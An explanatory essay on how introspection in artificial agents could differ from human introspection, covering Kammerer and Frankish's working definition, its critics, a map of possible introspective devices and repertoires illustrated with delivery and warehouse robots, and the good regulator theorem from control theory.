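# How introspection in artificial agents may differ from human introspection

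## What counts as introspection?

Introspection is a means of learning about one's own current mental states. A woman introspects when she notices that she is getting angry, or that she no longer believes a friend's excuse. Philosophers generally think that she can learn these things in a way that nobody else can. Most work on introspection concerns humans, but in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) asked how any cognitive system, natural or artificial, could represent its own mental states.

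Kammerer and Frankish expect that sophisticated agents will need information about their internal states to regulate themselves, and that they will increasingly have to communicate it. A care robot, which works with people, will need concepts of mind close to human ones. Agents that deal mainly with other artificial agents will not need such concepts, and if they develop through their own self-improvement, their forms of introspection may end up very different from the human one. Looking for such forms requires a definition of introspection that does not assume the human form.

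### The working definition

Kammerer and Frankish propose that a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a form that it can use to control its behaviour as it acts. They break this definition into three conditions, which concern the target, nature and function of introspection.

The target of introspection is the system's own current mental states. "Current" covers both passing states, such as a perception or a flash of annoyance, and standing ones, such as a long-term memory that is not currently active. "Mental" covers the states of everyday psychology, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, together with variants and analogues that psychologists and roboticists posit or that one might attribute to an AI system. Much of the later dispute is about what counts as such an analogue.

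Introspection produces representations, in a sense that is neutral between theories of representation. Its function is to make information available for control. Someone who realises that he badly wants to start an argument can leave the room, or he can decide whether to mention the temptation based on the effect he hopes to have on others. The information only has to be available, so what a person finds in meditation counts even if it never guides any action. A further assumption, which is not part of the definition, is that the information will be accessible across the whole system, usually as a belief about one's own mind or as a feeling that readily leads to such a belief.

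A system can meet the target condition by representing a mental state without representing it *as* mental. Suppose a night guard writes in his log that a man in a grey coat went in at nine. If the man is a spy, the guard has recorded a spy's movements, even though the log doesn't mention spying. Philosophers call this the *de re* reading, and Kammerer and Frankish apply it to introspection. A device inside an agent might sort the agent's internal states into type A and type B and trigger different behaviour for each, without having any concept of belief or mind. If the A-states are in fact beliefs, the device represents beliefs. A stricter reading would count only systems that have the concept of a mental state, which would exclude many of the unfamiliar forms of introspection that Kammerer and Frankish want to find.

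The definition is liberal, but it excludes some ways of learning about one's own mind. Kammerer and Frankish say that a scientist who works out her mental states by applying a theory to her brain scans is not introspecting, because with present technology this method would not usually give her information she could use to control what she is doing at the time.

### Four terms and a delivery robot

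Self-monitoring, metacognition, self-report and introspection overlap, and writers on artificial agents sometimes treat them as the same thing. The example of a robot that carries parcels across a city helps to distinguish them.

A gauge tracks the charge in a robot's battery, and when the charge runs low the robot heads back to its depot. This is self-monitoring, since the robot tracks one of its own internal states, but it is not introspection, because battery charge, like a car's fuel level, is not a mental state.

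The robot also has a plan for reaching the next address, which relies on a stored map that shows a footbridge as open. The plan and the map entry are first-order states, meaning they are about the task or the world. An added component could estimate how likely the plan is to work, using the age of the map entry and how much the planner's candidate routes differ. When the estimate drops below a threshold, the robot slows down and takes another camera reading before committing to the plan. With this component, the robot monitors and controls its own cognition, which is metacognition. If its plan counts as a mental state, or as a close enough analogue of one, the estimate also satisfies the working definition of introspection, because it represents a current state of the robot and helps determine what the robot does next.

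Kammerer and Frankish describe metacognition as close to what they mean by introspection, and in this case the two coincide. They can differ, because metacognition includes controlling cognition as well as representing it, and because introspection can have targets, such as a goal or an urge, that are neither right nor wrong. Caution alone is evidence of neither, since a rule that makes the robot slow down in fog responds to the fog and not to any state of the robot's own cognition.

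A self-report is a signal to another agent about the sender's internal states. Our robot makes one when it transmits "route uncertain" to a human dispatcher. It could also act on its estimate without transmitting anything. Or its software could send "route confirmed" at every departure, regardless of the estimate, which would be a self-report without monitoring. An engineer can check for this in a machine this simple, but when a system produces fluent sentences about itself, it is much harder to find out whether they are based on any internal monitoring.

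The robot is imaginary, but its abilities are modest. Kammerer and Frankish point out that many cognitive architectures (software frameworks that combine functions such as perception, memory and planning in one system) already represent which internal resources are free, or whether they have the knowledge a task requires.

### How people are supposed to do it

There is no agreed account of human introspection to compare the robot with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, revised 2024) lists requirements that nearly all contemporary philosophers of mind accept. Introspection must yield judgements only about one's own mental states, and only about those that are current or have just passed. Philosophers disagree about further requirements. Many say the process must be direct, or must detect a state that already existed, or must involve some special effort of reflection.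 This last requirement excludes constant, automatic monitoring of one part of a mind by another, and therefore excludes the robot's running estimate of its own plan.

Four theories dominate the discussion.

- **Inner sense.** John Locke wrote in 1690 of a faculty so like the outer senses that one might call it "internal Sense". In modern versions, such as David Armstrong's, a mechanism inside the mind monitors first-order states directly, much as perception monitors the surroundings.
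- **Transparency.** Here a person learns about her mind by attending to the world. To find out whether she believes that it will rain, she considers the weather, and if she concludes that it will rain she may infer that she believes so. Alex Byrne has worked this out as a rule of inference.
- **Self-applied theory of mind.** People interpret themselves with the same stock of assumptions about minds that they use to interpret others. Alison Gopnik supports the view with evidence that children who have just fallen for a trick cannot report their own earlier false belief at any younger age than they can ascribe a false belief to somebody else.
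- **Acquaintance.** David Chalmers and Brie Gertler, among others, hold that a subject stands in a primitive and unmediated relation to her own experiences, with no representation in between. It fits the working definition only as a limiting case.

These theories conflict as accounts of human introspection, but each might still describe how some possible mind introspects, so Kammerer and Frankish do not choose between them. They ask what choices an engineer would face in adding introspection to a simple mind that lacked it, and use those choices to work out the dimensions along which introspection could vary. They then place the existing theories along those dimensions.

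A famous set of psychological experiments supports the idea of self-applied theory of mind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study they ran in a shop, presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

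Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own responses often rely on shared assumptions about what causes such responses, rather than on any record of what went on in their minds. Their explanations are correct when those assumptions happen to be correct. In one study, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them with one or two descriptive passages missing. The omissions made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet most of those who had read the passages said that these had increased the impact, and readers whose extract had left them out predicted nearly the same effect. Because people could predict the reports this well without having read the passages in the extract, those who had read them could have produced their reports without introspection.

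Such a report is a confabulation. It seems sincere, but the speaker has made it up to fit instead of reading it off from the state or reason it purports to describe. The experiments do not show how common confabulation is in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to go wrong. They admitted, though, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Their claim also covers only the causes of a judgement or a choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they allowed that people can know their present attitudes and sensations with near certainty. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) takes this restriction further, arguing that a shopper who misses the influence of position has failed to identify a cause of her decision, which is different from failing to introspect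 the deciding. That seems right about the stockings, but it does not undermine the finding that people will explain themselves fluently and with apparent sincerity when they do not know the explanation.

### What a language model is

Much of the recent evidence about introspection in machines comes from language models, and a few facts about them are needed to follow it.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and computes how probable each possible next token is. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. During each run, the network computes arrays of numbers called activations, layer by layer, which change with the input. The network's weights are numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Users see only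 the tokens, but researchers with access to the network can also record the activations and change them mid-computation to see how the output changes.

Developers first pretrain such a model, adjusting its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, and often on people's ratings of its answers, until it responds like a helpful assistant. Because fine-tuning favours some answers over others, it can also change how the model describes itself.

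Both stages complicate the study of introspection. Human writing is full of people saying they are unsure or have just changed their minds, and a model trained to continue such writing can produce the same sentences whether or not anything in its activations corresponds to them. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses this as the "gaming problem", philosophers' name for the risk that a model passes a test for consciousness by drawing on patterns in its training text. The readers of Updike are a fair human parallel, since they needed only common assumptions about how stories affect people to say how his had affected them. A language model learns many such assumptions in pretraining. A model's statement that it is uncertain is therefore a self-report, and it takes an experiment to find out whether it is also introspection.

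### Is the definition too general?

Such an experiment tests for introspection under a particular definition, and two critics argue that the working definition is the wrong one.

In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar does not object to liberal definitions in general, but he argues that this one does not mark out anything a person could study. He compares it to a "science of Tuesdays", a phrase from the title of a book review by Jerry Fodor. Someone who learned all about a hundred things that happened on Tuesdays would still know nothing about the next. To show that the definition has this fault, Stoljar keeps its form and replaces its target. He defines "bistrospection" as the representation of local restaurants in a form that a system can use to control its behaviour. Nobody would set out to map the possible forms of bistrospection, which include a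 man looking up places to eat on his phone. They also include aliens landing in front of an Indian restaurant and mistaking it for a rival group's fuel store, since they are still representing a restaurant.

He also criticises the one exclusion that Kammerer and Frankish make. Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself, and presumably watched for signs of illness and acted on what he saw. Someone who monitored his own unconscious mental states in the same way, from behavioural evidence, would meet the definition. Replying that present technology makes such cases unusual doesn't help, because the project is about possible minds.

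Stoljar would narrow the definition by requiring that the states be conscious and that the process be distinct from the perception and inference we use to learn about other people's conscious states. Applying theory of mind to oneself would then not count as introspection. What the delivery robot does would not count either, unless someone can show that its plan is conscious.

The parody shows that the form of the definition is not enough to pick out a subject. But whether introspection is as miscellaneous as bistrospection depends on what is being represented. A restaurant is outside the system that represents it, whereas an introspected state belongs to the system whose behaviour the representation helps to control. The robot's low estimate, for example, can stop a bad plan before the robot moves. People who build such control loops repeatedly face the same problems, such as where the monitoring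 component gets its information and what happens when it is wrong. This is some reason to expect lessons from one case to carry over to another. The reason is weaker for a system that infers its states from its own outward behaviour, because its problems are largely those of observing anyone else. The narrower definition also has a drawback, since a researcher would have to establish that a machine has conscious states before asking whether it introspects, and there is no accepted way to do so.

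Zakharova writes about language models and gives three arguments, each of which she considers sufficient. One is that a language model has no persisting subject that could introspect. Each step of a conversation is a separate computation, perhaps in a different data centre, connected to the others only by the text, which the model rereads each time. She doubts that a written record can provide the continuity that makes someone the same person from one day to the next. She accepts that some readers will reply that a subject lasting for a single run of the network could still introspect, and the working definition allows this.

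Another argument starts from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's observation that a person can be wrong about whether she is hungry, but if she has her usual access to the hunger, she cannot wonder whose it is. A model that judges its own settings by reading text it has produced, as in an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan that Zakharova criticises, can be wrong about whose settings it is judging, because the text might have come from another system. Any other system could also read the text and reach the same verdict. This is a good objection to reports based on the model's own output, but a much weaker one to a report based on activations, which no reader of the text can see. Such a report would show privileged access, meaning information about a system's states that the system has and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Experiments are needed to determine whether language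 models have such access.

Her remaining argument is against the definition itself. Zakharova observes that sweating and the immune system regulate the body through internal monitoring, and no one calls that introspection. She then describes a house with a thermostat in every room. The thermostats exchange readings and adjust the heating, an AI assistant works out the best settings from the occupants' habits, and the system sends updates to the owner's phone. This network monitors, regulates and reports on itself, but it plainly does not introspect. She anticipates the objection that temperatures are not mental states. But the working definition does not require a system to represent its states as mental, so the mechanism in the house could be identical to one that counts as introspective. She adds that if the thermostats' states happened to correlate closely with a person's mental states,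 that person could "introspect" by checking the readouts.

The first half of this is less damaging than it looks, because two processes can share a mechanism and still differ in what they are about. A camera works the same way whether its owner photographs a landscape or herself. Sweating fails the target condition, and presumably also the assumption that introspective information is accessible to the whole system. The readouts are harder to deal with. Kammerer and Frankish could accept them as introspection, since they speculate about prostheses that would add to people's introspective capacities. But they would then have to accept that their scientist with her brain scans is also introspecting, provided the scanner is fast enough.

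Kammerer and Frankish already gave a general reply to critics in their 2023 paper. They say they are offering a working definition for thinking about self-representing systems from an engineer's point of view, not analysing the ordinary concept of introspection or the one philosophers of mind use. Readers who want to keep the word "introspection" for a richer notion can call the liberal one by another name and still contribute to the project. This answers much of Zakharova's criticism, because a persisting subject and freedom from misidentification belong to the richer notion. However, a positive finding under the working definition shows only that a system represents its own states in a usable form, not that it is conscious or has a self to know.

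The reply does not answer Stoljar, who doubts whether findings about one form of introspection will tell us anything about another. He never claimed that the definition departs from ordinary usage, and only research that found connections between the forms could remove his doubt. Thermostats also remain a problem. If analogues of belief count as mental states, someone has to explain why the robot's plan is an analogue and a thermostat's reading is not. One might point to the plan's role in the robot, where it combines stored information with a goal and is revised when the evidence changes. But that is a difference of degree, and Kammerer and Frankish give no test for how much of it is enough.

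## In what ways could introspection vary?

Kammerer and Frankish use the engineer's point of view both to define introspection and to explore how it could vary. They imagine a "minimal mind", which has sensors, can act on its surroundings and lives among other minds of the same kind. It has first-order states such as perceptions, beliefs and desires, but it cannot introspect. To give it that ability, an engineer would have to install an introspective device, a mechanism that takes in information about the mind's states and produces representations of them. Each decision she makes about the device is one way introspection could vary.

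They start from a mind without introspection to avoid assuming that all introspection must have human features. This assumption is easy to avoid with perception, because everyone knows of animals that perceive differently, such as snakes, which see infrared light, and bats, which find their way by echo. Introspection has no such familiar examples, so people may assume that only the human kind exists.

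### Three decisions about a device

The first three decisions are about what goes into the device, what comes out, and how much the rest of the mind can change what happens in between.

The input to introspection can be more or less direct. In a mercury thermometer, the temperature moves the mercury. A weather app also represents the temperature outside, but through a long series of steps. A direct introspective device resembles the thermometer, because the first-order state immediately causes the representation of it, or is even part of that representation. An indirect device works from distant effects of the state, such as the system's outward behaviour.

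The output of introspection can be more or less conceptual. A sensation such as warmth varies continuously and has no parts that a mind could rearrange, whereas the belief "I am afraid of the dog" is built from concepts that recur in "I am afraid of the exam" and "she is afraid of the dog", and it supports further inferences. Many outputs fall between the two, such as a sensation that readily triggers beliefs, or a belief that is cut off from the person's other beliefs. Kammerer and Frankish acknowledge that this dimension combines three features that could vary independently: how conceptual the output is, whether its components recombine, and how well it connects with the system's other beliefs.

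Flexibility is the extent to which the wider system can directly modify the device. People who move abroad can learn new social norms and switch between them and the old ones, so the mechanisms that represent norms are flexible. The mechanisms that represent the size of objects are inflexible, and many visual illusions persist even when the viewer knows about them. A device can also be flexible in only some respects. For example, a mind might control when it introspects and which states it examines, but not how the device works.

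Theories of human introspection can also be read as descriptions of possible devices. Based on Kammerer and Frankish's descriptions, the theories occupy roughly the following positions, which are shown alongside some that no theory of human introspection occupies.

| Possible device | Input | Output | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | Direct | Nonconceptual | Low |
| Inner sense that applies concepts | Direct | Conceptual | Low |
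| Inner sense that applies a learned theory | Direct | Conceptual | High |
| Theory of mind, applied by the whole person | Indirect | Conceptual | High |
| Theory of mind, applied by a specialised module | Direct or indirect | Conceptual | Low |
| Self-applied social perception (unoccupied) | Indirect | Nonconceptual | Low or high |
| Flexible inner sense (unoccupied) | Direct | Nonconceptual | High |

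In one of the two theory-of-mind entries, the person interprets herself and can learn to do it better. In the other, a subsystem interprets her automatically, and how direct this is depends on whether the subsystem receives information from inside the mind or only observes behaviour.

Transparency is harder to place because the input to Byrne's rule can be read in two ways, though its output is clearly conceptual. A person's belief that it will rain triggers the inference, which suggests a direct link, but she is attending to the weather rather than to her own mental state, which suggests an indirect one. Kammerer and Frankish mark acquaintance with a question mark on their diagram because it is only a limiting case.

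Kammerer and Frankish use the diagram mainly to draw attention to its unoccupied positions. Some philosophers think that people can literally see that a friend is angry, and Kammerer and Frankish imagine a creature that perceives its own emotions in this way. A subsystem monitors the creature's behaviour and the reactions of others, and produces a corresponding colour experience. When the creature's voice rises and people back away, it sees red and so learns that it is angry. Signs of sadness make things look blue, and signs of bitterness yellow. In a flexible version, training could produce new colours for finer distinctions between emotions.

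The other unoccupied position is an inner sense that learning and attention could adjust, so that the same creature picks out quite different patterns in its mental life at different times. Some forms of meditation may come close, though Kammerer and Frankish are unsure whether these practices offer enough flexibility.

A mind could also have different introspective devices for different kinds of state. Some existing theories suggest this, since they apply to beliefs and desires but not to sensations. Devices could vary in accuracy, speed and the resources they use. They could also identify a state in different ways, by selecting it from among others, building up a representation of it over time, or predicting it.

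### Repertoires

The engineer has settled the format of the device's output but not what the output will represent. A device's introspective repertoire, as Kammerer and Frankish call it, is the set of distinctions and characterisations the device can make. One device might distinguish emotions from moods, while another groups them together. Two devices might both pick out moods, but one characterises them as moods and the other as a kind of perception. A device might also group mental states without characterising them. If it does characterise them, it can do so wrongly, and Kammerer and Frankish suggest that some errors could benefit the creature that makes them.

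The type of introspective device limits which repertoires it can have. A nonconceptual device can characterise mental states only in limited ways, and a highly flexible device can change its repertoire over time.

To compare repertoires, Kammerer and Frankish start with five features that people commonly attribute to human introspection. These attributions need not be correct, because they use the features only to divide up the possibilities.

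A repertoire might separate states like belief, which are supposed to match the world, from states like desire, which are satisfied when the world comes to match them. This difference is called direction of fit. A repertoire might also separate perceptual states, such as seeing and feeling pain, from cognitive ones, such as supposing and calculating. It might group together the states that have intentionality, meaning they are about something and can therefore be correct or incorrect.

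Relationality is broader than intentionality. A relational state consists at least partly in a relation to something, but it may have no content that could be mistaken. For example, a person can believe in a step that isn't there but can't notice one. Kammerer and Frankish illustrate the difference with chimpanzees. Much of the evidence indicated that chimpanzees understand what others see and know but not what they falsely believe. If chimpanzees understand themselves in the same way, they represent their own states as relations to actual things, with no idea that those states could misrepresent. Later experiments suggest that apes can track false beliefs in some settings, but this kind of introspection is possible whether or not any ape has it.

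The last feature is phenomenality, the subjective feel that many philosophers ascribe to pains and colour experiences. It is the clearest case of how introspection could group states by one property and characterise them as having another. Kammerer and Frankish are illusionists, who hold that phenomenality is an illusion. On their view, human introspection characterises some states as phenomenal, but no state really has that property, so introspection must group those states by some other property.

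They also describe two features of mental states that human introspection seems not to detect. The first is how much energy a state uses. Mental arithmetic, for example, probably uses more than daydreaming. People cannot tell by introspection how much energy their thinking uses, but a device could, much as a personal computer reports how much memory is in use. The second is when a belief was formed. A person cannot introspectively sort her beliefs into those formed before the age of twelve and those formed later, whereas a computer routinely records when each of its files changed.

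Three imaginary creatures show how far a whole repertoire could depart from the human one.

The phenomenalist has a single device that characterises every state it detects, including beliefs, plans and perceptions, as a primitive feeling. These feelings are as distinct from one another as red is from green. By introspection alone, it can detect only that state X is present, though it may learn from experience that X tends to follow state Y or to occur when food is near.

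The neuralist describes its own states in neuroscientific terms, such as dopamine levels and the firing rates of particular pathways. The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks humans could learn to introspect like this. Kammerer and Frankish need only the weaker claim that some creature could.

The controller represents its states only as capacities to affect the world. Where a person introspects her belief that her card's PIN is 3336, the controller introspects that it can pay and withdraw money. When a stranger threatens it, it introspects that it can still run but can no longer walk straight or talk back, rather than that it is afraid.

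Kammerer and Frankish leave open whether any of these repertoires would work efficiently. The controller seems well equipped to choose its next action but badly equipped to explain a failure, since fear and exhaustion could remove the same capacity but call for different remedies. The neuralist may have the opposite problem, because it has detailed information about its internal condition but needs further inference to get from a dopamine level to a decision.

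### Unity

An engineer could install several introspective devices that use different processes and repertoires. She could either have a shared workspace combine their outputs into a single representation before the rest of the mind receives anything, or let each device influence behaviour independently. Independent devices may work without conflict if they monitor different kinds of state, but they may compete for control if they monitor the same states.

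Kammerer and Frankish therefore add a scale that runs from extreme unity, with one device and a narrow repertoire, to extreme disunity, with many uncoordinated devices and varied repertoires. Most theories of human introspection assume one mechanism or a few coordinated ones, but Eric Schwitzgebel has argued for radical disunity. Some systems may not have a definite place on the scale. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023) uses an example from a science fiction novel, a mind that is neither clearly one mind in many places nor clearly a group of communicating individuals. Some of its processes are therefore neither clearly introspection nor clearly communication.

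A short notation brings devices, repertoires and unity together. Write D₁, D₂ and so on for devices, R₁, R₂ and so on for repertoires, and u for the degree of unity between the devices. A possible form of introspection is then

PIₓ = u{DᵢRⱼ, Dᵢ′Rⱼ′, ...}

Each pair inside the braces consists of a device and the repertoire it uses. Devices and repertoires have separate subscripts because two devices can share a repertoire, and one device can switch repertoires.

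### A warehouse robot on the map

Suppose a robot moves crates around a warehouse. It has a planner, which chooses sequences of moves, and a map of what is on each shelf. Its builders have added two monitors. D₁ is a battery monitor with fixed settings, and D₂ is a trainable monitor that estimates whether the current plan will succeed.

Suppose D₁ measures both the battery's charge and how much power the planner is drawing, and flags the current plan as energy-intensive when the draw passes a fixed threshold. D₁ then represents a feature of the plan, and if the plan is a close enough analogue of a mental state, D₁ is an introspective device. If it measured only the battery's charge, it would not belong inside the braces, because charge is not a mental state. D₁ is direct, because the planner's activity causes the reading with little in between. Its output is a varying quantity with no parts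 to recombine, which puts it near the nonconceptual end, although the flag moves it slightly away from the extreme. It is inflexible, because nothing the robot learns or decides can change the threshold. Its repertoire, R₁, distinguishes plans that use a lot of energy from plans that use little. R₁ uses none of the five human features and one of the non-human ones, energy cost.

D₂ takes as input the scores that the planner gives its candidate plans, the age of the map entries those plans rely on, and a log of how similar plans turned out. The scores and ages come from inside the system and the log records outward behaviour, so D₂ is somewhere between direct and indirect. It outputs records such as "plan 14 likely to fail; entry for shelf 6 probably false". The components of these records recombine, and the robot's scheduling program can use them together with delivery deadlines, so D₂ is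 near the conceptual end.

Kammerer and Frankish's flexibility dimension concerns what the system itself can directly change. If technicians retrain D₂ every night, D₂ is still inflexible, because the robot isn't making the changes. If the robot can start the retraining itself whenever D₂'s estimates go wrong, and can direct D₂ to one plan or another, but cannot alter the format of the records, then D₂ is fairly flexible.

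Its repertoire, R₂, is richer than R₁. When D₂ finds a bad plan, the robot replaces the plan, and when D₂ finds a bad map entry, the robot goes back to look at the shelf. R₂ therefore groups states by direction of fit, although it does not describe them in those terms. It does not separate perceptual from cognitive states, because D₂ never examines camera input. D₂ arguably characterises a map entry as having intentionality when it marks the entry as probably false, and it characterises the entry as relating to something when it names the shelf. R₂ has no category for phenomenality. It does use the age of map entries, which is a simple version of the other non-human feature, time of origin.

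That leaves unity. Both devices monitor the current plan, so without coordination D₁ could halt a plan for its cost just after D₂ had approved it. Suppose that a small program combines the two outputs, abandoning plans that are costly and likely to fail but allowing costly plans that will probably work. The robot then has two quite different devices that cooperate, and its form of introspection is

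PI = u{D₁R₁, D₂R₂}, with u moderate.

Kammerer and Frankish do not say how to measure u, so "moderate" is the most precise value available. The notation is more useful for tracking changes. Retraining might enable D₂ to distinguish plans that fail because something blocks the aisle from plans that fail because the gripper slips. Its repertoire would then become R₃, and the robot's form of introspection would become u{D₁R₁, D₂R₃}, with no new device. If the builders remove D₁, the sensor on the planner's power supply, only D₂ remains.

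### Placing real models

The robot was easy to place on the map because its description could include whatever the map required. Dołęga, in *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, tried to place two formal models from psychology that weren't designed with the map in mind.

Researchers first developed signal detection theory for radar. Suppose an observer must say whether a faint light flashed. Her internal response varies from trial to trial, so responses on trials without a flash form one bell curve and responses on trials with a flash form another, further to the right. The distance between the two means, written d′, measures her sensitivity. She adopts a criterion, c, and reports a flash whenever her response exceeds it. If d′ is one standard deviation and c lies midway between the means, she detects about 69 per cent of the flashes and reports a flash on about 31 per cent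 of the trials without one. If she raises c to the mean for flash trials, she reports a flash on only about 16 per cent of the trials without one, but detects only half of the flashes.

Jorge Morales has proposed that introspection works in the same way. A conscious experience, such as a pain, has an intensity, which he calls its mental strength. The experience produces a noisy internal response, and the person judges from that response whether she is in pain, or which kind of pain she has. A weak pain can occasionally produce a strong response, and noise alone can lead her to report an experience she is not having.

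Dołęga could not give this model a single position. It looks direct if the important step is the response, which the experience itself produces, but indirect if the important step is the judgement, because many researchers regard setting a criterion as a kind of inference. He also found it hard to say whether the output is conceptual. The model classifies a response as belonging to one class or another, which resembles a judgement, but it may do no more than tell two types apart. Only its flexibility was fairly clear, since introspection on this model can target any conscious experience and the person seems to have some control over the criterion.

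Dołęga's other example is a metacognitive network, a design by Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans that connects two neural networks. The first learns a task such as detecting a visual stimulus. The second compares the first network's input with its output, unit by unit, and uses the differences to place a high or low bet on whether the first network is right. Dołęga places the design towards the indirect end because the layer that bets receives only these differences. He counts its output as conceptual because a bet expresses something like a degree of belief. He considers it inflexible because the second network's connections to the first are fixed and it needs retraining for each new task.

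He concludes that the framework can accommodate such models, but that they will tend to occupy fuzzy regions of the map instead of points. One reason is that several different devices could carry out the computation a formal model specifies. To reduce the ambiguity, he suggests adding dimensions such as reliability, precision (by which he means how far introspection distorts its targets) and phenomenal opacity (how aware the subject is that she is introspecting).

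Adding dimensions will not solve all of these problems. If Morales's model does not specify which step counts as introspection, its place on the map will be just as ambiguous with six dimensions. The problem about concepts may be less serious than it looks, because Kammerer and Frankish assign format to the device and content to the repertoire. For example, a device could produce the belief "this is type 2", which is conceptual in format but contains almost no information about the state.

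A different weakness of the existing dimensions is that they combine features that can vary separately. Dołęga has to read flexibility as combining where a system can direct its introspection with how far it can modify the process. Morales's model scores highly mainly on the first count, while the warehouse robot's D₂ scores well mainly on the second, since it can relearn its task but examines only plans and the map entries behind them. The two have similar flexibility scores for different reasons, so someone who knew only their scores could not predict how either would behave. Splitting such dimensions would probably help more than adding new ones.

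Kammerer and Frankish call their map a first sketch and invite others to revise it. They have since revised it themselves in the reply that closes *The Landscape of Introspection*, which reprints their paper with fifteen commentaries.

### Can argument alone shrink the map?

All of this assumes that introspection could in principle lie anywhere on the map. Kammerer and Frankish consider two arguments that would exclude large parts of it before anyone builds or studies a system. The first is the argument from phenomenality:

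1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. It has genuine mental states only if some of them are phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be in them.
3. Introspection reveals phenomenally conscious states to their owner as they really are.
4. So every introspecting system has an accurate introspective grasp of its phenomenally conscious states.

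If this is right, no creature could introspect purely as a neuralist or a controller does, and none could be thoroughly mistaken about its own feelings.

Kammerer and Frankish reject the second and third premises, but their reason depends on their illusionism and will not persuade readers who believe in phenomenal consciousness. Their next reply is meant for those readers. Even if "genuine" mentality requires phenomenality, we can coin the word "mental\*" for states that function like mental states without being phenomenal, and then study introspection\*, which targets states that are either mental or mental\*. The argument would restrict the use of a word but barely change the inquiry.

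They also have a reply that does not depend on illusionism or on new words. The third premise is most plausible if introspection means an immediate awareness that involves no representation. If introspection meant forming representations of one's states, the premise would imply that a creature unable to form them could not have conscious experiences, which few people would accept. But if awareness and representation are separate, there could be a "qualiablind" creature that has experiences and is immediately aware of them, yet cannot make judgements about them or use them to control what it does. Immediate awareness by itself therefore contributes nothing to control, so a researcher who studies introspection as a means of control can set it aside.

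Even if its premises are true, the argument also proves less than it seems to. It concludes that every introspecting system has some accurate grasp of its experiences, not that each of the system's devices provides one. In the notation, it places no restriction on what else appears inside the braces. A creature could know its pains exactly as they are and also have a controller's device for its plans.

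The argument from transcendental subjectivity draws on Immanuel Kant's claim that a subject must be able to attach "I think" to any representation that is to count as its own:

1. A system can introspect only if it has genuine mental states.
2. It has genuine mental states only if it can judge of them, "These are my thoughts."
3. Making that judgement requires the concepts of self and of thought.
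4. So every introspecting system has both concepts in its introspective repertoire.

This would exclude every system whose devices are all nonconceptual, along with the phenomenalist, which has only concepts of feelings. Kammerer and Frankish reply as before, coining "mental\*\*" for states that function like mental states but do not require these concepts. They then continue their discussion in terms of introspection\*\*.

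A Kantian could object that the requirement is not just about words, because information about a state is of little use to a system that cannot tell whose state it is. Suppose two warehouse robots run their planners on the same server, and one robot's monitor reads the other's plan by mistake, so the wrong robot stops. Control therefore depends on linking each state to the right system, but the builders can do this by connecting each monitor to only one planner, and the robot then needs no concept of itself. Zakharova would call this functional self-monitoring, since she holds that introspection proper must give a subject knowledge of its own thoughts as its own. That is a reason not to credit the robot with self-knowledge, but excluding its monitor from a map of ways to support control would require showing that the monitor is impossible or useless, and the argument does not show this.

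One drawback of the starred terms is that they broaden a definition Stoljar already considers too broad to identify a subject of research. Each term adds states that merely function like mental ones. Stoljar's narrower definition would exclude self-applied social perception and the theory-of-mind devices, but it would still allow more than one form of introspection. He gives the example of a "Russellian mind", named after Bertrand Russell, which is directly acquainted with its conscious states in a way that he doubts humans are.

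Refuting the two arguments does not show that every form of introspection on the map is worth having. Kammerer and Frankish call a region of the map interesting if it includes forms of introspection that efficiently provide information for control, and more interesting if those forms are far from the human one. But efficiency depends on the system. Information that helps one creature control itself may be useless to another, and many possible minds would gain nothing from any kind of introspection.

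## Why would a self-regulating agent represent its own states?

A thermostat regulates a room's temperature by turning the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when it is warm enough. It does this without representing its own states, and it would work no better if it did represent them. If a self-regulating agent needs to represent its own states, something about its task must make this useful. A well-known theorem in control theory seems to offer a general reason, because it links successful regulation to having a model.

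### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that controlling a system requires a model of it. Engineers at the time already modelled air traffic and flows of money between banks, but they regarded modelling as one of several possible methods.

The proof uses three sets of events. S contains the events in the system under control, such as the positions of aircraft around an airport. R contains the regulator's responses, such as instructions from the control tower. Z contains the outcomes, and a fixed rule determines the outcome of each combination of system event and response. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures unpredictability and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

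Suppose a room is cold, mild or hot on equal numbers of days. A regulator that heats it on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools it on hot days always produces a comfortable room, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If it also heated the room on half of the mild days, chosen at random, the room would be too warm one day in six, and the entropy would rise to about 0.65 bits. The entropy is zero whenever the outcome is constant, even if the room is equally stifling every day.

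The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same system event, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability, would then lower the entropy. But an optimal regulator already minimizes entropy, so all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a function from S to R, which assigns one response to each system event and is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

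The result is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. A regulator that switched at random between two equally good responses on mild days would be just as successful, but its behaviour would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby accept this, and say that all optimal regulators that are not models are "unnecessarily complex". Even the simplest optimal regulator need not contain a model in the usual sense. As Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, it behaves as if it first works out the system's state and then chooses a response, but the proof does not show that it goes through these steps internally.

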